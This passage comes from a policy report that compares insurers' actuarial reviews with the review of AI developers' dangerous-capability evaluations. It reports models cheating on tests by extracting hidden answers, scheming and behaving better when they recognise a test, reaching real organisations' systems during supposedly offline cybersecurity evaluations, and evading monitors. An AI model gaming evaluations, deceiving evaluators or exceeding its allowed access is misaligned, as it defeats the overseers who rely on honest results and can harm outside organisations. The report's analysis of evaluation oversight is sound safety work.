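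This may help explain why the Canadian evidence looks different. Weiss and colleagues report that Kelly, Kleffner and Li (2012) found no significant relationship between in-house actuaries and the absolute size of the error at Canadian insurers. If in-house actuaries lower estimates that are already too low, and slightly lower those that are too high, errors grow at some companies and shrink at others, and the average size may barely change. The countries' rules also differ, so this is only one possible explanation.

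### Who the outside actuary is

An outside actuary can still be lenient. Gaver and Paterson (2001), in *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management*, studied the reserves that 465 US insurers set in 1993 and the later corrections. Financially weak insurers tended to set aside too little. This essentially disappeared when both the auditor and the actuary came from the "Big Six", the largest accounting firms then. Actuaries from other firms had less effect. Gaver and Paterson suggested that Big Six actuaries insisted on higher reserves because they were more aware that the auditor could be sued if the insurer failed.

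The evidence covers reserves from a single year, and the weak insurers that hired two Big Six firms may have differed from the rest. Even so, it suggests that what an outside reviewer stands to lose can matter as much as whether the reviewer is an employee. Ireland lets the reviewing actuary come from the insurer's audit firm. On this evidence, that could make the reviewer stricter, although it looks like a weakness in the rules on independence.

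More recent work is less favourable to outside actuaries. *The use of client-engaged specialists to support opportunistic estimates* (Ege, Imdieke and Stuber, 2025) examines how much outside actuaries hired by US insurers affect "opportunism" in the reserve, meaning estimates that serve the managers' interests. The actuary's effect was nearly half as large as the auditor's. Reserves were more opportunistic at insurers with more permissive actuaries and less so at those using larger actuarial firms. The link with permissive actuaries was stronger when the insurer had a reason to manipulate its figures, and it persisted even with a high-quality auditor.

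An insurer that can choose among consultants may therefore be able to find one who will support the figure it wants. The Irish limit of three consecutive reviews by one firm does not prevent this, since the insurer also chooses the next firm.

Rank also seems to matter among employees. Kamiya and Milidonis (2018), in *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion*, studied US insurers with in-house actuaries from 2007 to 2014. They found that actuaries who were also company officers, and so faced the same incentives as other managers, had different reserving practices from those who were not. This finding is relevant to the EU rule that will let the holder of the function at a small insurer sit on the board. It also fits the concern about Equitable Life, where the actuary was the chief executive.

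Supervisors may influence the estimates too. Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022) used detailed data from US regulators and found that insurers became much more conservative in their reserving in the year of a regulator's examination and the two years after it. An examination every few years could usefully supplement a check inside the company, though more cautious estimates may or may not be more accurate.

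Studies disagree about how well outside monitors work. *Reserve Management and Audit Committee Characteristics*, a study of US property-liability insurers, summarizes earlier research as showing that auditors and regulators are generally ineffective at detecting or limiting inappropriate reserve management. For auditors, it cites a 1996 paper by Petroni and Beasley, which Gaver and Paterson extended by adding actuaries. The two papers' results are compatible if an auditor alone can do little about a reserve and much depends on the actuary who examines it.

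### Does any of this research isolate the Solvency II function?

None of these studies tests the Article 48 function itself. They use North American data and examine a narrower role. A US appointed actuary certifies a reserve but is not legally required to do everything the European function does, such as giving opinions on underwriting and reinsurance. The US studies also compare one kind of actuary with another, so they cannot show how much having an actuarial function improves an insurer's estimate.

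Measuring the effect in Europe would be difficult. Almost every EU insurer had to have the function from the same day in January 2016, so there is no obvious comparison group. The rules for valuing provisions and setting capital also changed that day, so a researcher who found smaller errors after 2016 could not easily tell which change had caused them. Some countries already required insurers to have an actuary. In Finland, for example, the supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, noticed that some functions had produced their reports by extending the responsible actuary's earlier ones.

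Ireland may offer a better test. Insurers there have outside reviews only every few years, so in any given year some have just had one and others have not. A researcher could compare how much the two groups later had to correct their estimates. Part of the data is public, because non-life insurers publish tables of claims payments and past estimates in their yearly solvency reports. The test would measure the value of a second actuary but would provide little evidence about the function itself.

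### What a failed insurer can show

When an insurer collapses, investigators can in principle read the actuary's reports and the board's minutes to learn who knew what. Under-reserving is a common cause of such collapses in the United States. Weiss and colleagues cite a study by the rating agency A. M. Best that attributed 42% of insolvencies among property-casualty insurers to inadequate prices or deficient reserves.

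The Dutch life insurer Conservatrix went bankrupt on 8 December 2020, while Solvency II was in force. It had been transferred to a new owner, Trier Holding, in May 2017, according to the government gazette, Staatscourant (2021). The finance minister and the supervisory board of De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank that supervises Dutch insurers, commissioned an evaluation, which Roelof Konterman and Pauline van der Meer Mohr carried out and published as *Het rapport van de evaluatiecommissie Conservatrix* (2021).

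The commission had to establish whether DNB and the finance ministry had acted adequately, whether the law was sufficient, and whether they had applied it correctly. It recognised DNB's effort in a complex case but concluded that earlier and firmer intervention at the start might have changed the outcome, according to a letter to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house. It also stressed that Conservatrix was primarily responsible for its own products and that the company's governance structure made it harder to supervise and correct. DNB replied that the recommendations aimed to improve supervision and the legal framework.

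These conclusions are useful evidence about supervision, but they do not settle how well the actuarial function worked, because they do not establish that the provisions were too low, that the function missed a problem, or that it warned the board about one. Some of the trouble may also predate the function, since the commission looked back as far as 2004 for context.

To judge the function after a failure, an investigator would need to know where the warning stopped. The possible answers call for different remedies:

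| What happened | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The actuary did not see the shortfall | Better data, more expertise or a second actuary |
| The actuary saw it and kept quiet | Protection from managers, personal liability |
| The actuary warned the board, which did nothing | A duty on the board to give reasons, a copy to the supervisor |
| The board told the supervisor, which acted late | Stronger powers or earlier intervention |

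An inquiry limited to whether the supervisor did its job can miss the first three possibilities, although the supervisor's files may help to assess them.

### Why corrected errors leave no trace

Even a complete set of inquiries into failed insurers would be misleading, because it would include only the errors that nobody corrected in time. Every insurer in the set would have had an actuarial function, so the function would seem never to work.

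Consider two invented countries, each with 1,000 insurers. In both, a quarter of the insurers with a serious uncorrected error go bankrupt.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers that begin with a serious error | 100 | 20 |
| Errors that the function catches and the board corrects | 80 | 0 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 20 |
| Insurers that fail | 5 | 5 |

The function prevents four out of five serious errors in Country A and none in Country B, but both countries have five failures. The countries differ in the first two rows, which outsiders can't see. An actuary who persuades a colleague to change a development factor before the accounts are final leaves no sign of it in the published figures.

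The published figures can even make a good function look bad. When, in 2026, the motor insurer's actuary finds the shortfall of 18.6 and the board raises the reserve, the correction shows up as a loss, and a researcher would record an error for 2025. If the actuary had accepted the convenient explanation that claims handlers had paid sooner, the 2026 figures would have looked better and the error would have come out later.

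Counting the function's recommendations would not show reliably whether it catches errors either. Managers who expect a competent actuary to question a low factor may never propose it, so an insurer with few recommendations could have an excellent function or a timid one. The count can also depend on which document is used. The Irish opinions contained far fewer recommendations than the reports behind them.

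The function can also cause errors that nobody notices. An actuary who always argues for a higher reserve will rarely see the insurer fail, and the excess will return slowly as profit over the following years. Policyholders may have paid too much. Supervisors could see both kinds of error if insurers kept the first draft of each estimate and the function's changes, then compared both versions with later claims. If the final figures were no closer than the drafts over several years, the function would be adding little to accuracy, however good its reports were.

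## What can go wrong in an AI developer's evaluations, and who reviews them now?

Before releasing an advanced model, an AI developer tests whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or do AI research on its own. The developer may then conclude that the model is "below the threshold" at which it has promised stronger safeguards. Like an insurer's best estimate, this conclusion depends on data, a method and judgement. The developer also benefits from reaching it, because it can sell a model below the threshold sooner and with fewer restrictions.

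### From test runs to a claim

AI developers usually define a danger threshold by describing something a model could do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets High and Critical levels for areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Nobody can measure directly whether a model would cause a catastrophe, so developers pick tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability and count how many the model completes.

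Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least half of a set of programming tasks that take an expert 40 hours each. The staff connect the model to a harness, the software that lets it run commands and use tools. They then work on elicitation, for example by improving the instructions, giving the model more time and switching off safeguards that would make it refuse. In 20 attempts, the model succeeds 8 times, fails 6 times and cheats 6 times, for example by finding a file that contains the answer.

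If the staff count cheating as failure, the success rate is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%, below the threshold. If they exclude the runs with cheating, it is 8 ÷ 14 ≈ 57%, above the threshold. If they count cheating as success, it is 14 ÷ 20 = 70%. Even the 40% is uncertain, because with only 20 attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Before they can write "below the threshold", the staff must decide which rule is right, how much more the model might have achieved with better elicitation, and whether other evidence supports the result.

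In an AI evaluation, the tasks correspond to an insurer's claims records, and the scoring rule and elicitation correspond to the chain-ladder method. Allowing for what the tests missed is a matter of judgement, like choosing the last development factor. Weak elicitation makes the danger look smaller, just as a low development factor makes future claims look smaller, and the error can't be seen in the results.

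The wording of the threshold is another judgement. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons between reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepted that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a reader comparing this conclusion with an earlier one needs to know that the threshold changed, just as an insurer's director needs to know how much of a change in the reserve comes from a new assumption.

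### One model, three results

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, encountered cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

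| How METR scores a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The interval for the standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates, because METR calculates it assuming the rule is right. A reader who saw only the first row would think the result much more certain than it is. Insurers' boards face the same problem when a report gives a reserve's uncertainty under one method but omits how much the reserve would change under another.

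Each rule is defensible. A model that finds the answer through a shortcut has not shown that it can do the task, which supports scoring the run as a failure. But it might have managed the task without the shortcut, so this rule can understate its ability. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long horizon, so that rule is not neutral.

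METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but it no longer depends on METR's own measurement, and part of the evidence came from the company under review. The trend is also a weak guide to the most important case, a model that departs from it.

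Such reliance on judgement may become more common as tests become too easy. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer measure gains in capability. When a model passes every task, its developer knows it can do the hardest one but has to estimate how much more it can do.

### Faulty test data

The test tasks may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each candidate problem, but it stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

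OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they rejected working code. Others checked for features that the model had not been asked to add.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model with no information about the hidden tests would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

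OpenAI also found that every model it tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which meant the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, 6.2% of the set, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The best score had risen by about the same amount in six months, so an apparent gain that large could come from memory alone.

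Tests that reject working code make models look weaker, while leaked answers make them look stronger, and these errors won't necessarily cancel out. In a danger evaluation, rejecting working code is the more worrying fault, because the developer could miss a model that has crossed the danger threshold.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Automated agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 faulty tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

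In eight months, the best models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the answer or passed a test that accepted incomplete work. The human reviewers found tests that accepted incomplete work in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share the agents found. The audit may also have missed faults, because both groups looked only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

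OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits, which weakened its earlier results. But it had recommended the second benchmark before auditing it in this way. These scores matter for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI tracks progress in automated programming under its Preparedness Framework and uses such results in deployment decisions.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, as a driver slows down for a speed camera, so the test may reveal little about its normal behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published evaluations of scheming, in which a model appears to follow its developer's intentions while secretly pursuing other goals. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 all showed behaviour consistent with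 scheming in controlled tests, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*.

The researchers then trained models to reason about anti-scheming rules before acting. Covert actions, their measure of scheming, fell by up to a factor of 30. They warned that this result could be confounded, because a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested.

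Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators measure a misbehaviour rate of 5%. If training then makes it recognise 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%. The evaluators would report a 60% improvement, although the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use.

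Researchers can sometimes tell that a model recognises a test by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and found substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. It also found overt misbehaviour, including cheating and concealment, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret without access to the training records and the model's behaviour in everyday use inside the company.

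### Test environments that differ from their description

Even when the tasks are sound, the test environment may not be what the evaluators think it is. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither company had noticed the incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

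Such a mistake can harm outsiders, and it spoils the measurement. The evaluators meant to measure how a model performs against an invented target in a closed network, but in some runs they measured something else. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers who work with less restricted models to check the isolation before every evaluation, state what is in scope and monitor the runs as they happen.

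Anthropic's first review also missed some runs with internet access, and with them a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered this in August while assembling records that METR, an outside investigator, had requested. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, since the models' reasoning often described the targets as part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that some of this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on a model's stated beliefs. Its testing before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. One monitoring system would also have missed one of the incidents, because the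 model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Relying on a model's account in this way is like an actuary accepting the claims department's explanation of an unexpected result without checking the claim files.

### Who reviews evaluations inside the developer?

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which METR was still using in June 2026, the group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or an appointee decides whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group therefore has roughly the standing of an actuary giving an opinion on underwriting, except that its advice goes first to the executive who wants to sell the product.

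Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives its internal reviewers more formal power. If a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company's name for a danger threshold, the developers have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Under the 2025 versions of the framework, the company can't put the model on general release until a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. One such body is the AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg. On paper, its members can stop a release, but they work for the same executives as the people who built the model. Their power also depends on the evaluation, because the developers don't have to write a safety case if faulty tests put the model below the threshold.

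Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its policy on severe risks. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of that policy, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision when a model needed stronger safeguards, and had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust is a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and its members hold no shares in the company.

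Anthropic also has its evidence reviewed by staff who did not produce it. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) published two reviews, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. Publishing an internal review is unusual, and it lets outsiders see where the company's own experts disagree. But the internal team works for the same company as the people who wrote the report, and it lacks the kind of legal protection that Article 268 gives insurers' key functions.

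The Trust can now request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the company's regular accounts of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, both pointed out that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least request a review of the next one. This power is difficult to assess because nobody has used it. The Trust may have been satisfied with the report, or it may lack the staff to know what to question.

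### Outside evaluators by invitation

Developers also let outside organisations test their models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release, as a supplement to its own evaluations. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. Government institutes and nonprofits bring methods and suspicions that a company's staff may lack. But the developer usually decides whom to invite, what they can see and how long they have.

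A developer may also control what outside evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reported an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review was only to check for confidential information, and said that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR cautioned that the public should not treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

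METR had more information when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. According to its updated review, it read a version with five passages that the public version omitted, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, and explained the differences between them. Outsiders can therefore see how the assessment changed, whereas corrections inside an insurer leave no such public record.

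METR has also tried a broader format. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This schedule is closer to the actuarial function's yearly cycle than testing before each launch would be. The companies took part voluntarily, though, and each approved the disclosure of its own information.

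Tests shortly before release can also come too late. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. The problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally before release, and the danger depends partly on their monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't judge from the finished product. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside the developers, but the July incident supports the argument.

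### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which developers promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

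The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, and the choice drew attention to conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The research on outside actuaries at US insurers gives this concern some support.

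On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, and says that evaluators need expertise in how evaluations go wrong and should not hold equity in the company they examine. METR had separately agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

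OpenAI's arrangements took longer and caused more argument. In October, the company dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. The public evidence does not settle who is right, but the dispute could make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

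On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the developer's intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
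| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), with a test of its monitoring to follow |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the task closest to a technical review of evaluations. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task). The pilot covers only alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, and only those OpenAI runs on the later stages of training. It does not cover the company's capability tests, including those for dangerous abilities.

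The Apollo Research pilot is larger, with six people working for four months. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It starts from claims, such as that training did not encourage models to undermine their developer's control, and looks for evidence against them. Apollo Research had recommended this method in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) because a specific claim can turn out to be false. The method therefore suits statements such as "below the threshold".

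The assessors have less access than employees do. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve the company before any substantive conversation with anyone else. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal messages, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Article 268 gives an insurer's actuary freer access to staff.

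*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can describe how the deletions affect its conclusions. It can publish information it learned only from an employee if OpenAI formally confirms it, and if OpenAI refuses, it can report the refusal. These rules let readers see that something is missing, which is better than a silent omission, but if OpenAI refuses, they won't learn what the employee said.

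Mowshowitz welcomed the four choices but concluded that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. He was least convinced by Goodfire, whose role he compared to contract work. Korbak took a similar view of the pledge. Their reading of the terms seems fair, although a first pilot could grow into something broader.

As of late November 2026, the embedded evaluations had produced agreements and access but few findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described OpenAI's reports as still to come, and Apollo Research's four months will run into 2027. Nobody can yet tell whether an embedded evaluator will find a faulty test that the developer's own staff missed, or how the developer will respond.

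### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

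Under that chapter, signatories divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles:

- oversight of how the company assesses and reduces the risks, for example by a committee of the board;
- ownership of the risks by suitable senior executives;
- support and monitoring, led by at least one executive who does not also run the business that creates the risk, such as research or product development;
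- assurance, in which an internal auditor or someone in a similar post reports to the board or another independent body on whether the processes are adequate.

The monitoring role resembles the risk management function at an insurer, and the assurance role resembles internal audit. The Code has no separate counterpart to the actuarial function, because it does not require a named expert to review the company's evaluations and report to the board on how reliable they are. A company could assign that work to the assurance role, but an auditor who checks whether staff followed the procedure may not notice that a test rejects correct answers.

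The Code is more specific about the evaluations themselves. Signatories commit to rigorous tests by qualified teams, and to enough elicitation to avoid underestimating the model's capabilities. They should also reduce the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately performing badly. These commitments address several of the errors described above, but the developer decides how much work is enough to meet them.

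Signatories also commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exceptions are understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce. But the judgement that a new model is "similarly safe" depends partly on the developer's own evaluations, so a faulty test could lead the developer to skip the outside check that might have found the fault.

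Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, with any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to start in August 2026. Unlike the holder of the actuarial function in Ireland, the staff who ran the tests do not have to send the regulator their own signed opinion.

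## What would an equivalent function at an AI developer do?

Nobody appears to have proposed that AI developers copy the actuarial function, so the mapping below is original to this report. It describes a hypothetical technical review team inside the developer that checks the evidence behind statements such as "below the threshold" and reports to the board. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and proposals for internal audit already include some parts of this function.

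### The nearest existing proposals

The closest design work is on internal audit. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that developers should have auditors who are independent of senior management, report to the board, and examine whether risk management and other controls work. He acknowledged that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the people involved can recognise an ineffective practice.

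*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of an AI model, of the systems around it (such as access controls) and of the company's governance. Audits of the model, which include checking whether its evaluations are valid, give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they also cost the most, go out of date fastest and interfere most with releases.

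Internal audit would not replace a technical review, because auditors mainly check whether staff followed the company's procedure. A technical reviewer would read the transcripts of the test runs, score them again and judge what can be concluded from them about the model. If one team did both jobs, nobody independent would be left to audit the technical review.

The nearest policy link between the actuarial function and AI concerns the models that insurers use. The EU AI Act treats some uses of AI as "high-risk", including risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret that classification. Hadjistyllis (2026) writes in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe, that the guidelines will determine whether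 insurers' pricing models face duties on human oversight from December 2027.

The Actuarial Association of Europe's response of 14 July 2026, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines*, proposes that actuarial sign-off under the actuarial function should count as "meaningful human oversight". It argues that actuaries already have binding obligations to validate, challenge and adjust model outputs before use, and that the Commission should build on this instead of duplicating it. The proposal covers Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 6(3), which exempts some systems from the high-risk class.

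The request on Article 6(3) is the weaker one. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft, human involvement "has no effect" on the classification. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that human involvement may still matter when a provider assesses whether a condition for the exemption applies, such as the system performing only a narrow procedural task. The exemption is also unavailable to systems that profile individuals, and the Actuarial Association of Europe itself thought that individual insurance pricing models plausibly do so.

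The request on Article 14 is more plausible, but Solvency II only requires the function to give an opinion on the overall underwriting policy. An insurer can comply without an actuary approving any particular pricing model, so the sign-off that the association wants to rely on would need a separate rule. The guidelines still appear to be in draft. Even if the Commission accepted the proposal, actuaries would oversee an insurer's use of a model, but nobody in a similar role would check the developer's tests of it.

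### How the duties carry over

The table matches the main duties in Articles 48 and 272 with their counterparts at an AI developer.

| Actuarial function | Technical review function | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the technical provisions | Reviews the developer's risk estimate for a model | Partial |
| Checks the quality of the data | Checks the validity of tasks, runs and grading | Close |
| Separates different kinds of obligation | Separates results for different kinds of task | Close |
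| Reports uncertainty and sensitivity | Shows how the result changes with the scoring rule and the elicitation | Close |
| Compares estimates against experience | Compares results before release with later findings | Close for capabilities, poor for catastrophes |
| Explains changes from year to year | Explains changes in tests, scoring and thresholds between models | Close |
| Gives an opinion on underwriting | Gives an opinion on release and access policy | Loose |
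| Gives an opinion on reinsurance | Gives an opinion on whether safeguards hold under stress | Loose |

The measurement duties carry over best. The two opinions are harder to transfer because they depend on features of insurance that an AI developer lacks, such as premiums and contracts.

### Reviewing the risk estimate

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk from general-purpose AI (GPAI). They can express the estimate as a range of numbers or as a word such as "moderate". An insurer's provisions are a sum of money, so later payments show how far off they were, but nobody can check an estimate of "moderate" in the same way.

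The function would therefore be most useful for checking the model's capabilities, which are the measurable part of the estimate. Later tests can contradict a claim such as "The model succeeds in fewer than 25% of attempts." The Code makes such claims more likely because it normally requires signatories to sort models into measurable risk tiers defined by capability.

The function should also keep the estimate separate from any allowance for error, as Solvency II does. Signatories of the European Commission's Code must apply a "safety margin" that allows for weak elicitation, improvements in the model after the assessment and safeguards that fail. A developer that reports an estimated success rate of 20% and a margin of 10 percentage points can compare the 20% with later results. If it reports only a combined 30%, nobody can tell afterwards how much of that figure came from the tests and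 how much was added as a precaution.

The Code already requires a changelog when a developer updates its report on a model. The function would also split changes in results between models into their causes, as an actuary does for changes in a reserve. Suppose a developer measured a success rate of 15% for last year's model and 9% for its successor, because a stricter scoring rule lowered the rate by 8 points and the new model's greater ability raised it by 2. Without that breakdown, the board might conclude that the new model is less dangerous, when it is in fact more capable.

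### Are the tasks, runs and grades valid?

Insurers' data must be accurate, complete and appropriate. The Code's counterparts are internal validity (a result is as accurate as possible in the test setting) and external validity (it is a suitable guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere). Developers can show internal validity by, for example, running enough attempts, keeping test answers out of the training data and inspecting transcripts in detail. For external validity, they can document how the test environment differs from real conditions.

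A reviewer could test these claims directly:

- regrade a random sample of runs without seeing the original grades;
- check that a known correct solution passes each task's test;
- search the training data for the tasks and their answers;
- read the transcripts of runs that the staff discarded;
- confirm that the environment matches its description, including whether the model can reach the internet.

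Each item responds to a type of error developers have already found in their own evaluations. The checks need access to all the runs, because a small sample can easily miss a fault. Under the Code, signatories give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one task in six were faulty, about the share OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, five random runs would include no faulty task about 40% of the time ((5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.40). The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would have little reason to if the first five showed no faults.

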